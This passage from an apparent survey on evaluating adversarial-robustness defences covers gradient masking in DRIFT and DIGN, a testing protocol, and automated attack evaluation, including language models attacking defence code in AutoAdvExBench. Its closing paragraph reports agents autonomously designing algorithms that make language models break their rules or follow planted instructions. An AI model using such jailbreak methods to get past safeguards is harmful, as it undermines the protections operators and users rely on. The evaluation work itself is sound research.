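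They also plotted the loss along two random directions and found a smooth surface. If the directions were unit vectors, as the description implies, the plot extends only about 0.012 from the image in L2 distance. A perturbation that changes every value by the attack budget of 4/255 has an L2 length of about 6.1, which is about 500 times that distance.

The attacks are more informative. Those in DRIFT's main results average five gradients per step, but averaging more lowered accuracy further. On a vision transformer at 4/255, accuracy fell from 57.6% with five gradients to 44.4% with ten and 38.6% with twenty. At 8/255, it was 18.5% with twenty. With only four filters, an attacker can compute the exact expected gradient without sampling, by averaging one gradient from each filter. Guesmi and Shafique report no such attack.

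Perpendicular gradients also offer limited protection when there are only four. If the four have equal length, their average is at 60 degrees to each. To first order, an L2 perturbation along the average therefore raises the loss through each filter half as much as a perturbation of the same size made for that filter alone. Guesmi and Shafique's theorem covers only perturbations made on a single filter, so it does not limit this attack.

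The ablation suggests that the training terms that separate the gradients mainly hinder the attacker's search. Without them, a ResNet kept 75.7% accuracy when the attacker ignored the filters and 3.7% when the attacker averaged over them. Adding them barely changed the first figure, to 76.2%, but raised the second to 53.8%. Some of that increase could be genuine robustness, so the obvious next test is an attack that uses an exact average over the filters.

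### Nearly perpendicular gradients in DIGN

Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *DIGN*, report a more striking result with continuous noise. They start from an adversarially trained network, freeze its weights and insert small learned functions in front of its activations. They train these functions with Gaussian noise on the pixels, then add 50 passes of a bilateral filter. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Version | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
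|---|---|
| Original network | 46.99 |
| Original network with noise | 39.04 |
| Learned functions and noise | 69.99 |
| Learned functions, noise and filter | 76.11 |
| Learned functions, with noise and filter off | 37.38 |

The full version has 82.31% clean accuracy and only about six million parameters. It is more accurate under AutoAttack than the best model that Stalder and colleagues tested, which is much larger.

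Ye and colleagues attribute the gain to gradients that are nearly perpendicular from one noise draw to the next. Without the filter, the mean cosine between these gradients was 0.00095, compared with 0.43 for the original network with noise. They present this as a change in how the network responds to noise, but their analysis shows that such gradients also take more draws to average.

The cosine gives an estimate of how many draws are needed. If the gradients have similar lengths, the part common to all draws accounts for about a thousandth of a single gradient's squared length. An average of 20 draws, the number used in the main CIFAR tests, would then have a cosine of only about 0.14 with the true expected gradient. Reaching 0.7 would take about 1,000 draws. Without the filter, accuracy under PGD fell from 74.9% with 5 draws to 68.7% with 30, the largest number tested, and was still falling.

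With the filter, it fell only from 80.5% to 79.7% over the same range. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign of stability, but a curve can also look flat when every point uses far too few draws. They did not report the cosine between gradients for the filtered network, so we don't know how many draws it needs.

Two other attacks left almost the same accuracy as AutoAttack. One removed the noise while making the adversarial image and treated the filter as the identity in the backward pass, leaving 75.81%. The other, Square Attack, averaged 20 noisy predictions for each score and left 75.69%. This agreement is some evidence in the defence's favour. But the first attack optimized against a network without noise, and the second chose its changes using noisy scores, so both could have missed many adversarial examples.

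Switching off the noise in the unfiltered version lowered accuracy to 37.38%, below that of the original network, so DIGN's learned weights do not provide the extra robustness by themselves. In VOneNets, more than half the robustness gain survived the same change. Averaging over noise may have moved the decision boundary, since a weak common gradient can mean that the average loss is flat near the image, but that flatness does not establish how far away the boundary is. Repeating the attack on a few dozen images with thousands of noise draws would be a much stronger test, and planted adversarial examples could show whether the search works.

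### A protocol for a suspect layer

The following order starts with the decisive tests that take little compute. The evaluator should choose the images, norm and budget in advance and use them for every test.

1. *Build a matched baseline.* Train the same architecture without the layer, using the same data and training method. If possible, also switch the layer off in the trained network, to separate the effect of the learned weights from that of the layer.
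2. *Run a sound ordinary attack.* Use many steps, several restarts and a loss that does not saturate, and fix any fault that the failure indicators reveal.
3. *Change only the backward pass.* Keep the weights and the forward pass, and try several substitutes for the layer's derivative.
4. *Average the gradient if there is noise.* Raise the number of draws until accuracy stops falling, then check that more steps or a different loss do not lower it again. If the model chooses from a short list of options, average over all of them.
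5. *Run a query attack.* Give it the same number of queries on the target and on a control known to be weak.
6. *Measure paired boundary distances.* Compare the same images with and without the layer, and test each network's adversarial examples on the other.
7. *Compute a certificate where one exists.* Check that it bounds the network as deployed, including its noise and number format.

Before trusting a high score, the evaluator should also run the strongest attack on planted adversarial examples. An image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it.

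| Outcome | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Accuracy falls when only the backward pass changes | The original attack missed adversarial examples, and the fall is a lower limit on how many |
| Accuracy still falls as draws or steps increase | The attack is unfinished, so the current figure is too high |
| A query or transfer attack fools images that the gradient attack missed | Masking, if the gradient attack was otherwise sound |
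| The attacks agree but miss planted examples | Nothing about robustness, because the attacks are too weak |
| The attacks agree, find planted examples and leave accuracy above the baseline | Some real robustness is plausible, but its size is uncertain |
| The gain remains with the layer or its noise switched off | The learned weights probably moved the boundary |
| Distances grow, and the baseline's shorter adversarial examples fail on the new network | The boundary probably moved for those images |
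| A valid certificate covers the budget | No adversarial example exists for those images within the budget |
| No certificate is available | No evidence either way |

The apparent gain over the baseline may not be real, because both measured accuracies are upper limits on the true accuracy under attack. If the strongest attacks leave 50% accuracy with the layer and 45% without it, the true figures could be 40% and 44%, which would mean the layer reduced robustness. The comparison is most convincing when the attack on the network with the layer is at least as thorough as the attack on the baseline.

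### How far evaluation can be automated

AutoAttack made the ordinary attack in step 2 much easier, but it is not enough on its own for several kinds of defence. It badly overestimated the robustness of one k-WTA network, and its stopping rule makes it unreliable for noisy networks. Pintor and colleagues also found that its code returns the clean image when the attack fails, so an evaluator who tests its output on a second network may be testing unaltered images.

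*Auto-ART* lists further gaps, including that TRADES, a common form of adversarial training, can mask gradients at some training settings. In other networks, one part of the loss dominates the gradient and misdirects the attack. An attack designed for this problem did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. The paper's software screens networks for masking before running attacks that need more compute, and the paper reports that 92% of the flagged cases were correct. That figure does not measure how many masked networks the screen missed.

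Language models can now do part of the work of adapting an attack. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, gave them code for 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simpler versions written for a self-study course. An attack counted as successful if it cut accuracy to less than half the clean figure. The researchers split the task into four stages, and the best model on the published code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed them for this many of the 51:

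| Stage | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence correctly | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Mount a working FGSM attack | 13 |
| Mount a working PGD attack | 11 |

Old software caused many failures, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. Gradient masking caused others. In one case, the model wrote a custom gradient that returned the sum of the input pixels, which was nonzero but useless for finding adversarial examples. When a defence's obfuscated gradients blocked PGD, the model never found the right fix.

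In the 2025 conference version of the benchmark, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues report that their best combination of agents broke 37% of the published defences and 87% of the simpler ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% and 79%. Much better models are now available, so these figures probably understate what current agents can do.

Agents have since begun to design attacks as well as apply them. In *Claudini* (2026), agents repeatedly proposed an attack algorithm, implemented it and measured its performance under a fixed computing budget, with no human involved. The resulting algorithms beat more than 30 existing methods at making language models break their rules or follow planted instructions. The same loop could work for designing attacks on image classifiers, because a program can easily check whether a perturbation stays within the allowed size and changes the prediction. A successful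 attack by an agent would be as conclusive as one by a human, but evaluators would still need to run the planted-example test if the agent failed.
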